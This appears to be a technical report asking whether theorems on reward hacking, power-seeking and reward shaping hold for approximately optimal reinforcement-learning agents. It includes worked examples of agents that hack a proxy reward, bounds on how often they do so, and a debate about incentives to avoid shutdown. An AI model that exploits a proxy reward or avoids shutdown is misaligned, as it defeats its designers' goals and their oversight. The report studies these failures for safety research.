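# Do theorems about reward hacking and agent incentives hold for agents that are only approximately optimal?

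## Exactly optimal, nearly optimal, Boltzmann and satisficing policies

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Safety researchers have proved many theorems about such systems. Some concern reward hacking, where a system scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on what they wanted. Others concern incentives, meaning what an agent would gain from some course of action, such as avoiding shutdown or rewriting its own goals. Many of these theorems assume that the agent collects the highest expected reward possible. Trained systems generally fall short of that, by a little or a lot, so the theorems may not hold for them.

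### Returns, visit counts and proxies

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard version. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation.

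A policy running in an MDP produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Its return, written J, is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

There is a second way to compute the return, and several of the theorems depend on it. For each state s and action a, count the times that the policy takes a in s, letting a visit at step i count as γ^i instead of 1, and take the expected total. This is the visit count F(s,a), which some authors call the occupancy measure. Then

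J = Σ R(s,a) × F(s,a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. In other words, return is the reward vector times the vector of visit counts. Suppose a machine has one state and two actions, working (reward 1) and idling (reward 0), with γ = 0.9. Its visit counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. A policy that works 70% of the time has counts of 7 and 3, and so a return of 7. Rewards behave like prices here and visit counts like quantities, which is all it means to say that return is linear in the counts.

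*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this geometrically. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces and corners), and finding an optimal policy is a linear programming problem, which means maximising a linear function over that solid. The function reaches its maximum at a corner or, if there are ties, along a whole edge or face. Policies that come close to the maximum fill a slice of the solid next to it. A theorem about optimal policies therefore often covers only a single point, and applying it to trained agents requires checking whether its conclusion also holds in the slice.

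Designers seldom give a system exactly the reward function they have in mind. The true reward captures what they want, and the proxy reward is what the agent learns to maximise. Skalse and colleagues recall a well-known case from a racing game, in which a boat spun in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track. Their own example is a household robot with three rooms to clean. The owner values each clean room equally, so the true reward is 1 per room, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The owner should therefore prefer the robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, but training on the proxy would favour the one that cleans the attic.

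### What the theorems claim about optimal policies

Whether a theorem holds for approximately optimal agents depends partly on its logical form. A proof that every optimal policy does X implies nothing, by itself, about policies that are even slightly suboptimal. For example, Everitt and colleagues (2016), as described in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020), proved that an agent that maximises expected utility perfectly loses nothing by having the option to modify itself. Extending this result to an agent that falls slightly short of the maximum requires a separate proof.

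An existence claim of the form "some optimal policy avoids X" also holds for nearly optimal policies, because every optimal policy is also nearly optimal. But training produces one particular policy, and if two policies tie for best and only one leaves its sensors alone, the theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce that one. Including nearly optimal policies only adds more candidates. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a related existence result, that most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power, in the sense of staying alive and keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) restate this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* and then try to remove the assumption of optimality.

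Theorems of the form "no policy can do X" do not assume optimality, so they also hold for approximately optimal agents. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy, whether random or optimal, can have a return above 1/(1 − γ).

### Three ways of falling short

An ε-optimal policy is one whose return is within ε of the best achievable:

J(π) ≥ max J − ε.

Skalse and colleagues call the same thing "ε-suboptimal". ε is in units of return, so an ε of 1 is a serious shortfall if the best return is 10 but a trivial one if it is 10,000. The definition limits only the total loss, which could come from many small mistakes or one rare disaster.

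A Boltzmann-rational policy makes mistakes in a more orderly way. It picks each action with a probability that rises with the action's value v(a), the expected discounted reward that follows from taking it:

P(a) = exp(v(a)/T) / Σ exp(v(b)/T),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and T is the temperature. As T approaches zero the policy nearly always takes the best action, and as T grows it approaches a uniformly random choice. (In Turner and Tadepalli's formula T multiplies the value instead of dividing it, so their T is an inverse temperature. At T = 1 the two agree.) *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* has a similar dial, which it calls optimisation pressure: zero pressure gives the uniformly random policy and maximal pressure gives the policy that is optimal for the proxy.

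A satisficing policy accepts any option whose value exceeds a fixed threshold t:

v(a) > t.

Turner and Tadepalli credit the idea of satisficing to Simon (1956). The rule does not specify which acceptable option the agent chooses. One simple convention is to choose at random.

A small invented case makes the differences visible. An agent chooses once among three options worth 10, 9 and 2.

| Kind of policy | Option worth 10 | Option worth 9 | Option worth 2 |
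|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | always | never | never |
| ε-optimal, ε = 1 | allowed | allowed | allowed up to 12.5% of the time |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.025% |
| Satisficing, t = 8 | allowed | allowed | never |

An ε-optimal policy can take the worst option up to 12.5% of the time because it may randomise. Always taking that option, which is worth 2, would lose 8 and exceed the allowed loss of 1. But a policy that takes the best option seven times in eight and the worst option one time in eight has an expected value of exactly 9, which is within 1 of the maximum. The Boltzmann policy has an expected value of about 9.73, so it is also ε-optimal here. At a temperature of 10, it would take the worst option about 19% of the time and lose 1.9 on average, so it would not be ε-optimal.

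The example also shows that the wording of a conclusion can decide its fate. "The agent never takes the option worth 2" is true of the optimal policy and false of some ε-optimal policy for every ε above zero, since a policy can always take that option with probability ε/8. Call this a knife-edge result: it holds at exact optimality and can fail at any positive suboptimality, however small. "The agent takes the option worth 2 with probability at most ε/8" is a claim about the same choice that degrades gracefully, meaning that its error shrinks to zero as the agent's suboptimality does. (The 8 is the gap in value between the best option and this one, and worst-case bounds generally depend on such gaps.)

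The relaxations also differ in how they respond when the available options change. If a fourth option worth 100 is added, an ε-optimal policy with ε = 1 must achieve at least 99 on average, so it can take the option worth 10 with probability at most 1/90. The Boltzmann policy will almost always take the new option. The satisficing policy will still accept the option worth 9, because its threshold stays at 8. If only the option worth 2 is available, the satisficing policy accepts nothing, so a full definition needs a fallback. The Boltzmann policy also depends on the units of value. Multiplying the three original values by ten while keeping the temperature at 1 reduces the probability of the second-best option from 27% to less than 0.01%.

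### Near the optimum at the start, or near it throughout

Whether an agent is "within ε of the best" depends on when its value is measured. The definition in Skalse and colleagues compares expected returns, calculated before the first step. Tětek and colleagues call an agent that meets this standard an ε-optimizer "for the empty history". They also use a stricter standard, which requires the agent to be within ε of the best value still attainable after every history, meaning every possible sequence of actions and observations. The stricter standard implies the weaker one because the empty history is one of the histories, but an agent can meet the weaker standard and fall far short of the stricter one.

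Tětek and colleagues show this with a single observation. (They tell it about an agent that modifies itself, but it works for any policy.) The agent first sees a signal, which is α with probability ε(1 − γ) and β otherwise. It then chooses between action a, which brings a reward of 1 at every later step, and action b, which brings 0 for ever. Consider a policy that picks a after β and b after α. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the signal α turns up 1% of the time, and the policy then loses 9, discounted back to the start. The expected loss is 0.09, so from the start the policy is comfortably ε-optimal. Yet once α has appeared, the agent throws away everything it could still have had. A smaller ε makes α rarer and leaves the loss after it just as complete. (As printed, the example has the bad action follow β, the common signal. That would cost far more than ε, so the two signals must have changed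 places.)

Discounting hides late losses in much the same way. Suppose the best policy earns 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9. A policy that matches it for 44 steps and then earns nothing loses less than 0.1 in discounted return, measured from the start. That loss is acceptable if γ reflects caring less about the far future. But if γ was included only to make the computation manageable, the policy meets the formal standard and is still useless from step 45 onwards. The same mechanism causes trouble for agents that can modify themselves.

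Skalse and colleagues mention a notion from Brown and colleagues that is closer to the strict standard. A policy is "ε-value aligned" if its value under the true reward is close to optimal in every state. Boltzmann policies also avoid the worst of this problem, because the formula applies separately to each choice. After the rare signal α, a Boltzmann policy at temperature 1 faces options worth 10 and 0 and picks the bad one about once in 22,000 times.

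### Why theorise about optimal policies at all?

In practice, reinforcement learning rarely guarantees an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues describe the results of current deep reinforcement learning as often highly random and suboptimal, and say that one cannot assume agents will find an optimal policy. They cite Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated environment in which Zhang and colleagues obtained a cartwheeling behaviour in 2021 that beat earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. The earlier policies had therefore been far from optimal. Tětek and colleagues think that perfect maximisation and perfect knowledge are probably unattainable in any complex environment. Turner and Tadepalli argue that trained agents need not be even approximately reward-optimal, partly because reward changes a network during training without ensuring that the network will pursue reward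 in unfamiliar situations. None of the three relaxations above captures the possibility that a trained network doesn't pursue reward, since all of them still describe an agent by how well it does on a given measure of value.

*Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, includes a debate between Ngo and Alex Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorems, about whether theorists should start with optimal behaviour and relax it later or not study it at all. Ngo had questioned the claim that "most" utility functions give agents the same instrumental goals, such as self-preservation. Turner replied that he had mostly been discussing optimal policies, and Ngo answered that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He suggested that the optimal policy for a human would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproductive fitness, which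 would probably include being born with vast knowledge, and that this does not help predict what humans do.

Turner disagreed for two reasons. First, people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so anyone whose design is safe along realistic training paths but unsafe at the optimum needs a strong argument that training will stop before reaching it. Second, theorems about optimal behaviour are strictly easier to prove than theorems about ε-optimal behaviour, so it makes sense to start with them. He conceded in a footnote that the convergence proofs cover tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for every situation and which nobody uses for serious applications.

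Ngo questioned that footnote. He argued that almost none of the interesting convergence results hold for function approximation (using neural networks, for example, in place of tables), and that in anything like the real world the optimal policy would be impossibly complex and need infinite computation. He thought theorising about ε-optimality was more useful than theorising about optimality "by roughly ε", meaning only slightly more useful. In a rich environment, a policy within a small ε of the optimum is about as hard to reach as the optimum itself. Ngo wanted to reason about suboptimal systems directly. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the strategy game StarCraft, but could still state with confidence that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was not going to take over the world.

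Turner compared his approach to the physicist's spherical cow, a crude model that one improves by asking which differences from real cows matter. Ngo replied that this model gave the cow infinite weight, so that what looked like rolling downhill was really the cow swallowing the surrounding spacetime. Turner then offered an argument that does not assume optimality. He said that even without knowing what a very capable agent will do, we can rule out policies that are visibly worse than some alternative, and if humans can see that avoiding shutdown serves most goals better, a capable algorithm presumably can too. Ngo was still unconvinced, partly because the goals a network learns may look nothing like the reward functions the theorems cover.

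Turner later withdrew his objection. He wrote that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring him had been a serious error. He also wrote that the power-seeking theorems are interesting as results about the utility functions an agent uses in its internal planning, but not as results about optimal policies for a reward function.

That retraction matters, but it does not settle the question for every theorem. Turner's original defence is sound when a theorem's conclusion weakens only gradually as the agent moves away from optimality, because the idealised model then behaves roughly as the real agent does. If the conclusion can fail after any small departure from exact optimality, Ngo's complaint is correct even for agents that are very good at their task. And if real agents are far from optimal, as Ngo thinks they are, even a gradual bound may be of little use, because an error proportional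 to ε is small only when ε is small.

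## How far a nearly optimal policy can differ from an optimal one

How small ε has to be depends on the rewards, and it can be very small. Suppose an agent chooses once between two options. The safe option earns 1.00 on the proxy reward and 1 on the true reward. The other option, a hack, earns 0.99 on the proxy and −10 on the true reward. An exactly optimal agent always takes the safe option, so this proxy counts as safe under a theorem about optimal policies.

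An agent that hacks with probability p loses 0.01p of proxy return and 11p of true return. If it may lose up to 0.001 of proxy return, p can be as high as 0.1, and the true return is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. If it may lose up to 0.01 of proxy return, it can hack every time.

| Agent | Probability of hacking | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 0 | 1.0000 | 1 |
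| ε-optimal, ε = 0.001, worst case | 0.1 | 0.9990 | −0.1 |
| ε-optimal, ε = 0.01, worst case | 1 | 0.9900 | −10 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.9973 | −1.96 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.9999995 | 0.9995 |
| Satisficing, threshold 0.9, random choice | 0.5 | 0.9950 | −4.5 |

All six proxy returns lie within 1% of each other. Lowering the Boltzmann agent's temperature tenfold makes hacking almost 6,000 times less likely. The size of the gap doesn't affect the satisficing agent. Raising its threshold from 0.9 to 0.98 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.995 makes the agent perfectly safe.

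Less hacking gives a higher return under both rewards in this example, so the rewards rank policies in the same order. They are therefore not a hackable pair, which would require two policies ranked in opposite order. The harm arises because a difference of one unit in proxy return corresponds to a difference of 1,100 units in true return.

If the proxy values are swapped, so that the hack earns 1.00 and the safe option 0.99, the optimal agent always hacks and has a true return of −10. An ε-optimal agent with ε = 0.001 must still hack at least 90% of the time, but with ε = 0.01 it may never hack. The Boltzmann agent at temperature 0.01 hacks 73% of the time, and the satisficing agent still hacks half the time. So a theorem that optimal agents misbehave also has to be checked before it is applied to imperfect agents.

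### The ε/Δ bound

If one option in a single choice is worth Δ less than the best option, a policy that takes it with probability p loses at least pΔ in expected value. An ε-optimal policy can therefore take it with probability at most ε/Δ, and a policy that mixes only this option and the best one can reach that bound. If Δ is at most ε, an ε-optimal policy can take the worse option every time.

For decisions over many steps, the corresponding tool is the performance-difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002). *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) states it in the form most useful here, which compares a policy with the best achievable return. Write V*(s) for the best return attainable from state s, and Q*(s,a) for the return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The gap of that action is Δ(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a). With discounting,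 the lemma becomes

max J − J(π) = Σ F(s,a) × Δ(s,a),

where F(s,a) are the visit counts of π. In words, a policy's total loss is the sum of the gaps of the actions it takes, each weighted by how often it takes them.

The paper proves this for a fixed number of steps and deterministic policies, but the discounted version has a short proof. Q*(s,a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state. The gap at each step is therefore V* of the current state, minus the reward, minus γ times V* of the next state. If we sum these gaps along a run, discounting step i by γ^i, every V* except the first cancels with one from a neighbouring step. This leaves the best return from the start minus the return the policy collects.

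It follows that an ε-optimal policy's visits to actions with a gap of at least Δ add up to at most ε/Δ. This limits the total over all states and says much less about any one of them. If the policy visits state s an expected D(s) times, discounted, then it can take a bad action there with probability at most

ε / (D(s) × Δ).

When D(s) × Δ is below ε, the limit exceeds 1, so the policy may do anything in s. The rare signal of Tětek and colleagues led to such a state, with a D(s) of only 0.009. Discounting also makes D(s) small for states that the agent can reach only late in a run.

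The difference can be largest in states that the policy never reaches. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) points out that any action in such a state leaves the visit counts unchanged. Even an exactly optimal policy can take any action there, which matters if the environment later changes and makes those states reachable.

Rarity also limits the harm, at least if the true return uses the same discounting. Suppose the choice between the safe option and the hack arises only in a state with a visit count of 0.1. With ε = 0.001, the agent may now hack there every time, but this lowers the true return by 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, the same as hacking 10% of the time in the original case. The visit count cancels unless the designer cares about a late disaster as much as an early one.

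*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) argues that an action gap doesn't measure the difference between two policies, because it measures only the value lost by departing from the best action once. It proposes a "policy gap" instead, the smallest difference in value at a state between a given policy and any other policy that acts differently there. The lemma addresses this objection differently, by adding up the loss over every visit. With γ = 0.99, an action that reduces value by 0.01 each time reduces it by 1 in total if the agent takes it at every step.

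### Mistakes that are cheap only on the proxy

Researchers in reinforcement learning mostly study gaps in value between actions because these gaps affect how hard a task is to learn. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a policy's suboptimality gap as the smallest difference in value, over all states, between the best action and the next-best action, ignoring ties. The paper's bound on the amount of data the algorithm needs depends on such gaps.

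*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes a trade-off for an agent that estimates the value of each action and takes the one that looks best. The agent is unlikely to confuse two actions whose values differ greatly, though it would lose a lot if it did. It may well confuse actions with similar values, but then it loses little. This is reassuring for ordinary performance, but in the safe-or-hack example the agent's most likely mistake is only slightly worse on the proxy and far worse on the true objective. An error of a little over 0.005 in each estimate, in opposite directions, is enough to make the hack look better.

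One response is to enlarge the gaps between estimated action values, which *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) does with update rules that preserve optimality. In its experiments, these gaps were central to how well agents performed when they acted greedily on approximate values. This helps against estimation errors, but it doesn't limit how far an ε-optimal policy can differ from an optimal one, because the update rules don't change the returns that define ε.

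A designer could also change the proxy itself to allow for a suboptimal agent, and a result in game theory suggests how well this could work. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study games in which a leader, roughly like the designer of a reward function, commits to a strategy and a follower responds. A leader who plans for an exactly optimal follower may do much worse if the follower is slightly suboptimal, because the follower may switch to a reply that is only slightly worse for itself but much worse for the leader. If the leader instead plans for the worst reply within δ of the follower's best, then, under a mild condition, the leader's loss relative to the ideal case is proportional to δ when δ is small. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) uses the same worst-case rule as a benchmark. In one of its examples,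 the follower is nearly indifferent between two replies to one of the leader's actions, so the leader does better to choose a different action with a modest payoff.

This is a reconstruction of why the loss is proportional. Gan and colleagues define the inducibility gap as the largest Δ such that, for every follower action, the leader has some strategy that makes that action the follower's best reply by at least Δ. Suppose the leader plays the ideal strategy with probability 1 − δ/Δ, and otherwise plays the strategy that favours the desired reply. That reply is then best by at least δ, which rules out all the others. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most δ/Δ.

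In the example, raising the proxy value of the safe option from 1.00 to 1.10 would widen the gap from 0.01 to 0.11. With ε = 0.001, the agent could then hack at most 0.9% of the time, and its true return would be at least 0.9 instead of −0.1. However, the designer has to know which option is safe, and a designer who knew that in general would have much less need for a proxy.

### The worst case as a linear programme

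With two options it is easy to see which ε-optimal policy is worst. With many states and actions, finding it becomes a linear programme over visit counts. Let W(ε) be the lowest true return of any policy that is ε-optimal for the proxy. To compute it, minimise

Σ R_true(s,a) × F(s,a)

over all F ≥ 0 that satisfy two conditions:

Σ R_proxy(s,a) × F(s,a) ≥ max J_proxy − ε,

Σ_a F(s,a) = μ(s) + γ × Σ P(s | s′,a′) × F(s′,a′), for every state s.

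The first condition requires the policy to be ε-optimal for the proxy. The second requires visits to s to equal the probability μ(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from every state s′ and action a′. Any F that satisfies the second condition comes from some policy.

The methods used here are standard. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* shows that, in problems with finitely many steps, ε-suboptimal policies correspond to ε-suboptimal solutions of the linear programme, and vice versa. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) follows Altman (1999) in using this kind of programme for agents that must maximise one reward while respecting limits on others. In *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026)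 study the same two-stage problem for linear programmes in general, minimising a second quantity over all solutions within ε of the optimum. This report applies that two-stage problem to bound reward hacking.

ε appears only on the right-hand side of one constraint. By a textbook theorem that Istace and colleagues restate, the minimum is then continuous, convex and piecewise linear in ε. The convexity is easy to prove, and Lahiri (2024), in *Continuity in Parametric Linear Programming*, gives the argument for maximisation. Here it runs as follows. Take the worst policy for ε₁ and the worst policy for ε₂, and average their visit counts. The average is achievable, its proxy loss is at most the average of ε₁ and ε₂, and its true return is the average of W(ε₁) and W(ε₂). The worst policy at the average tolerance can only be as bad or worse.

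W never rises as ε grows, because a larger tolerance only adds policies. W is also convex, so it falls fastest at the start, and the first bit of suboptimality can do the most damage. If the example has a third option with proxy value 0.90 and true value −50, W starts at 1 and falls at a rate of 1,100 per unit of ε until it reaches −10 at ε = 0.01. It then falls at about 444 per unit until it reaches −50 at ε = 0.1, and stays there.

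If one optimal point is unique, meaning that all optimal policies have the same visit counts, the initial slope has a simple formula. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proves that the achievable visit counts are exactly the mixtures of those of deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many. For each of these policies that is not optimal, divide its true loss (how much worse than the optimum it is on the true reward) by its proxy gap, and let ρ be the largest such ratio. Any ε-optimal policy is a mixture whose average proxy gap is at most ε, so its true loss is at most ρε. Mixing the optimum with the policy that has the largest ratio achieves this loss for small ε. Hence

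W(ε) ≥ W(0) − ρε,

with equality until ε reaches the proxy gap of that policy. (If no other policy is worse on the true reward, as in the swapped example, the slope is zero.) With the third option included, the ratios are 11/0.01 = 1,100 for the hack and 51/0.1 = 510 for the newcomer, so the milder hack sets the slope although the other outcome is five times as bad.

The worst policy can be simple. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) shows that, under its conditions, a problem with N constraints has an optimal policy that mixes N + 1 stationary policies (ones whose rule does not change over time). The programme above has one constraint apart from the bookkeeping constraints, so a mixture of two is enough. The agent could toss a biased coin once at the start to decide whether to follow the optimal policy, as it usually would, or a bad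 one for the whole run.

The result therefore depends largely on the agent being able to randomise. In the two-option example, a deterministic agent would never hack for any ε below 0.01, but would be free to hack at 0.01. Similarly, in any finite environment, if ε is below the smallest gap in value between an optimal and a non-optimal deterministic policy, every deterministic ε-optimal policy is exactly optimal. This helps little in a large environment, where the smallest gap may be tiny because two policies can differ only in one rarely visited state.

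Even when the worst case changes continuously, it can change a lot over a small range. Istace and colleagues prove that when the first objective changes gradually, the minimum of the second quantity over exactly optimal solutions can jump, and that any positive tolerance removes the jump. In their two-variable example, the optimum is the point (3, 1) when a parameter equals −7.1. At −7, a whole edge running to the origin becomes optimal, and the smallest optimal value of the first variable drops from 3 to 0. They remark that the difference between exact and nearly exact solutions is often negligible in practice. The difference is negligible in the objective, but it can be large in the second quantity. As the hack's proxy value rises from 0.99 towards 1.00, the true return under exact optimality stays at 1 until the two options tie. With a tolerance of 0.001, the worst-case true return falls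 continuously from −0.1 when the hack's proxy value is 0.99 to −4.5 at 0.998 and −10 at 0.999.

W can jump only when there are infinitely many policies to choose from. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses convexity to show that the optimal value of a constrained problem varies continuously with the constraint bound in the interior of the range of feasible bounds. The result does not cover ε = 0, which is at the edge of that range. Suppose there is one safe option with proxy value 1 and infinitely many hacks with proxy values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each with a true value of −10. The only optimal policy is safe, but for every positive ε some ε-optimal policy always hacks. Large finite environments can come close to this behavior even though W is continuous in them.

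W is a worst case, and training doesn't search for the worst policy in the slice. The policy it reaches depends on the path it takes, which *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* models as steepest ascent on the visit counts.

### Boltzmann agents and the number of options

A Boltzmann agent's mistakes follow a formula, so its loss has a bound that depends only on the temperature T and the number of options n. For a single choice, the expected value is at least

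max v − T × ln n.

The proof is short. Let Z be the sum of exp(v(a)/T) over all options, so that ln P(a) = v(a)/T − ln Z. Averaging over the agent's choices and multiplying by T gives

expected value = T × ln Z − T × H,

where H is the entropy, the average of −ln P(a), which measures how widely the agent spreads its choices. Z includes the term for the best option, so T × ln Z is at least max v. Entropy over n options is at most ln n, the value for a uniformly random choice. Putting the two together gives the bound.

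A Boltzmann agent is therefore ε-optimal with ε = T × ln n, and it is usually much safer than the worst policy with the same ε. It chooses an option with gap Δ with probability at most exp(−Δ/T), which shrinks far faster than ε/Δ as T falls. In the safe-or-hack example at temperature 0.001, the bound gives ε = 0.0007. The worst policy with that loss would hack 7% of the time, while the Boltzmann agent would hack 0.005% of the time.

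However, an agent can be likely to choose an inferior option if there are enough of them. Suppose there is one best option and a million others, each with a gap of 1, and the temperature is 0.1. Each inferior option is about 22,000 times less likely than the best one, but together they are about 45 times more likely, so the agent picks one of them about 98% of the time. If all the inferior options are as harmful as the hack, its true return is about −9.8. Halving the temperature to 0.05 cuts their combined probability to 0.2%. A satisficing agent that chooses at random has the same weakness if the million options clear its threshold, and small changes in their values make no difference. The ε/Δ bound avoids this problem because it limits the total probability of all options with a gap of Δ or more, however many there are. A guarantee about an agent's total loss is therefore more useful than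 a guarantee about its temperature.

Two agents can be Boltzmann-rational at the same temperature and fail at very different rates, depending on whether they choose among whole plans or one action at a time. Twenty steps with two actions each make 1,048,576 plans. Suppose one plan succeeds, for a value of 1, and the rest are worth nothing. An agent that makes a single Boltzmann choice among complete plans at temperature 0.1 fails about 98% of the time. The definition in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* instead applies the formula at each step, using the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. At every step on the successful path, that agent chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. At the same temperature, it chooses wrongly about once in 22,000 times at each of these steps and fails about 0.09% of the time overall.

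The performance-difference lemma extends the bound to the step-by-step version. With m actions available in each state, the expected gap at every step is at most T × ln m. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most T × ln m / (1 − γ). With ten actions, γ = 0.99 and a temperature T of 0.01, this bound is 2.3.

### A test for any theorem

These tools suggest a way to check a theorem before applying it to an imperfect agent. The first step is to see which policies the theorem covers. If it covers all policies, ε is irrelevant.

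For a theorem that every optimal policy has some property, the gap is the difference between the maximum proxy return and the best proxy return that a policy without the property can achieve. Every ε-optimal policy with ε below that gap still has the property. In the original safe-or-hack example, "never hacks" has a gap of zero, "hacks less than half the time" has a gap of 0.005, and "has a positive true return" has a gap of about 0.0009. An exactly optimal policy has all three properties, but only the last two are guaranteed for a policy that is slightly suboptimal.

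A theorem may show only that some optimal policy has the property. If a policy without the property is also optimal, we learn little from the theorem, even about a perfect agent. Otherwise, every optimal policy has the property and the same calculation applies.

The next step is to compare the gap with the kind of error the agent makes. For a Boltzmann agent, the gap has to be large compared with the temperature times the logarithm of the number of bad options. For a satisficing agent, every bad option has to fall below the threshold. For an ε-optimal agent, the comparison requires knowing ε, which is measured from the best achievable return, and nobody knows that return in a large environment. If the gap is zero, the conclusion fails, and no measurement is needed to show it.

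## Reward shaping: a guarantee that holds for every policy

Some theorems apply to approximately optimal agents because they cover every policy. The best-known example concerns reward shaping, which means adding a helper reward to speed up learning. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it receives any reward, so designers are tempted to reward progress along the way.

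Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they gave the agent a helper reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Part of each circle headed towards the goal, so the agent collected the helper reward on every lap.

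Klassen's (2016) course slides on a 1999 paper, both titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward between positions gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. An agent that moves back and forth gains 1 every two steps. Without discounting, this eventually adds up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent gets more reward by never reaching it.

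The solution is to take the payment back when the agent retreats. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for increases in potential and charges it for decreases. In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now costs an extra 3, so a round trip costs 2, just as it did before the designer added anything. With discounting, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

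F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding F to any reward function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

### Why every return shifts by the same amount

Along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses the same amount when it leaves. The same happens at every later state, so the sum telescopes. After n steps it equals

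γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

As Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out, the first term vanishes as n grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The policy has no influence on the starting state. So for every policy π, good or bad,

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)],

where J′ is the return under the shaped reward.

Shaping lowers every policy's return by the same constant, including the best achievable return. A policy is therefore within ε of the best after shaping exactly when it was within ε of the best before. The same holds from any state s in the middle of a run, where shaping lowers every policy's value by Φ(s), so the guarantee also holds under the stricter, every-history standard of Tětek and colleagues.

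Ng and colleagues seem to have recognized in 1999 that the shaping guarantee extends to every policy. Klassen's slides include a remark that the formulas for values hold for any policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit Ng and colleagues with observing that the extension from optimal to arbitrary policies is straightforward.

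Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about the environment's transition rule, only potential-based terms are sure to preserve the optimal policies. A result from Jenner and colleagues matters more for imperfect agents. If an added term F preserves the optimal policies of every reward function, it must also preserve the ranking of all policies. This follows from the case of a reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Every policy must still be optimal after the designer adds F, so all policies have the same return under F alone. Adding F to any other reward then adds that same constant to every return. An addition that preserves the optimal policies of every reward function therefore also provides the guarantee for ε-optimal policies.

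### When the last potential does not cancel

If a run can end, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change which policy is optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this term must not depend on the agent's actions, and that setting the potential to zero in every terminal state ensures this. Suppose γ = 0.9, the starting state has potential 0, and the agent chooses between two exits. The first is worth 1 and has potential 0, and the second is worth 0.5 and has potential 5. After shaping, the first is still worth 1 but the second is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, so even an exactly optimal agent trained on the shaped reward takes the second exit, which is worth less under the original reward.

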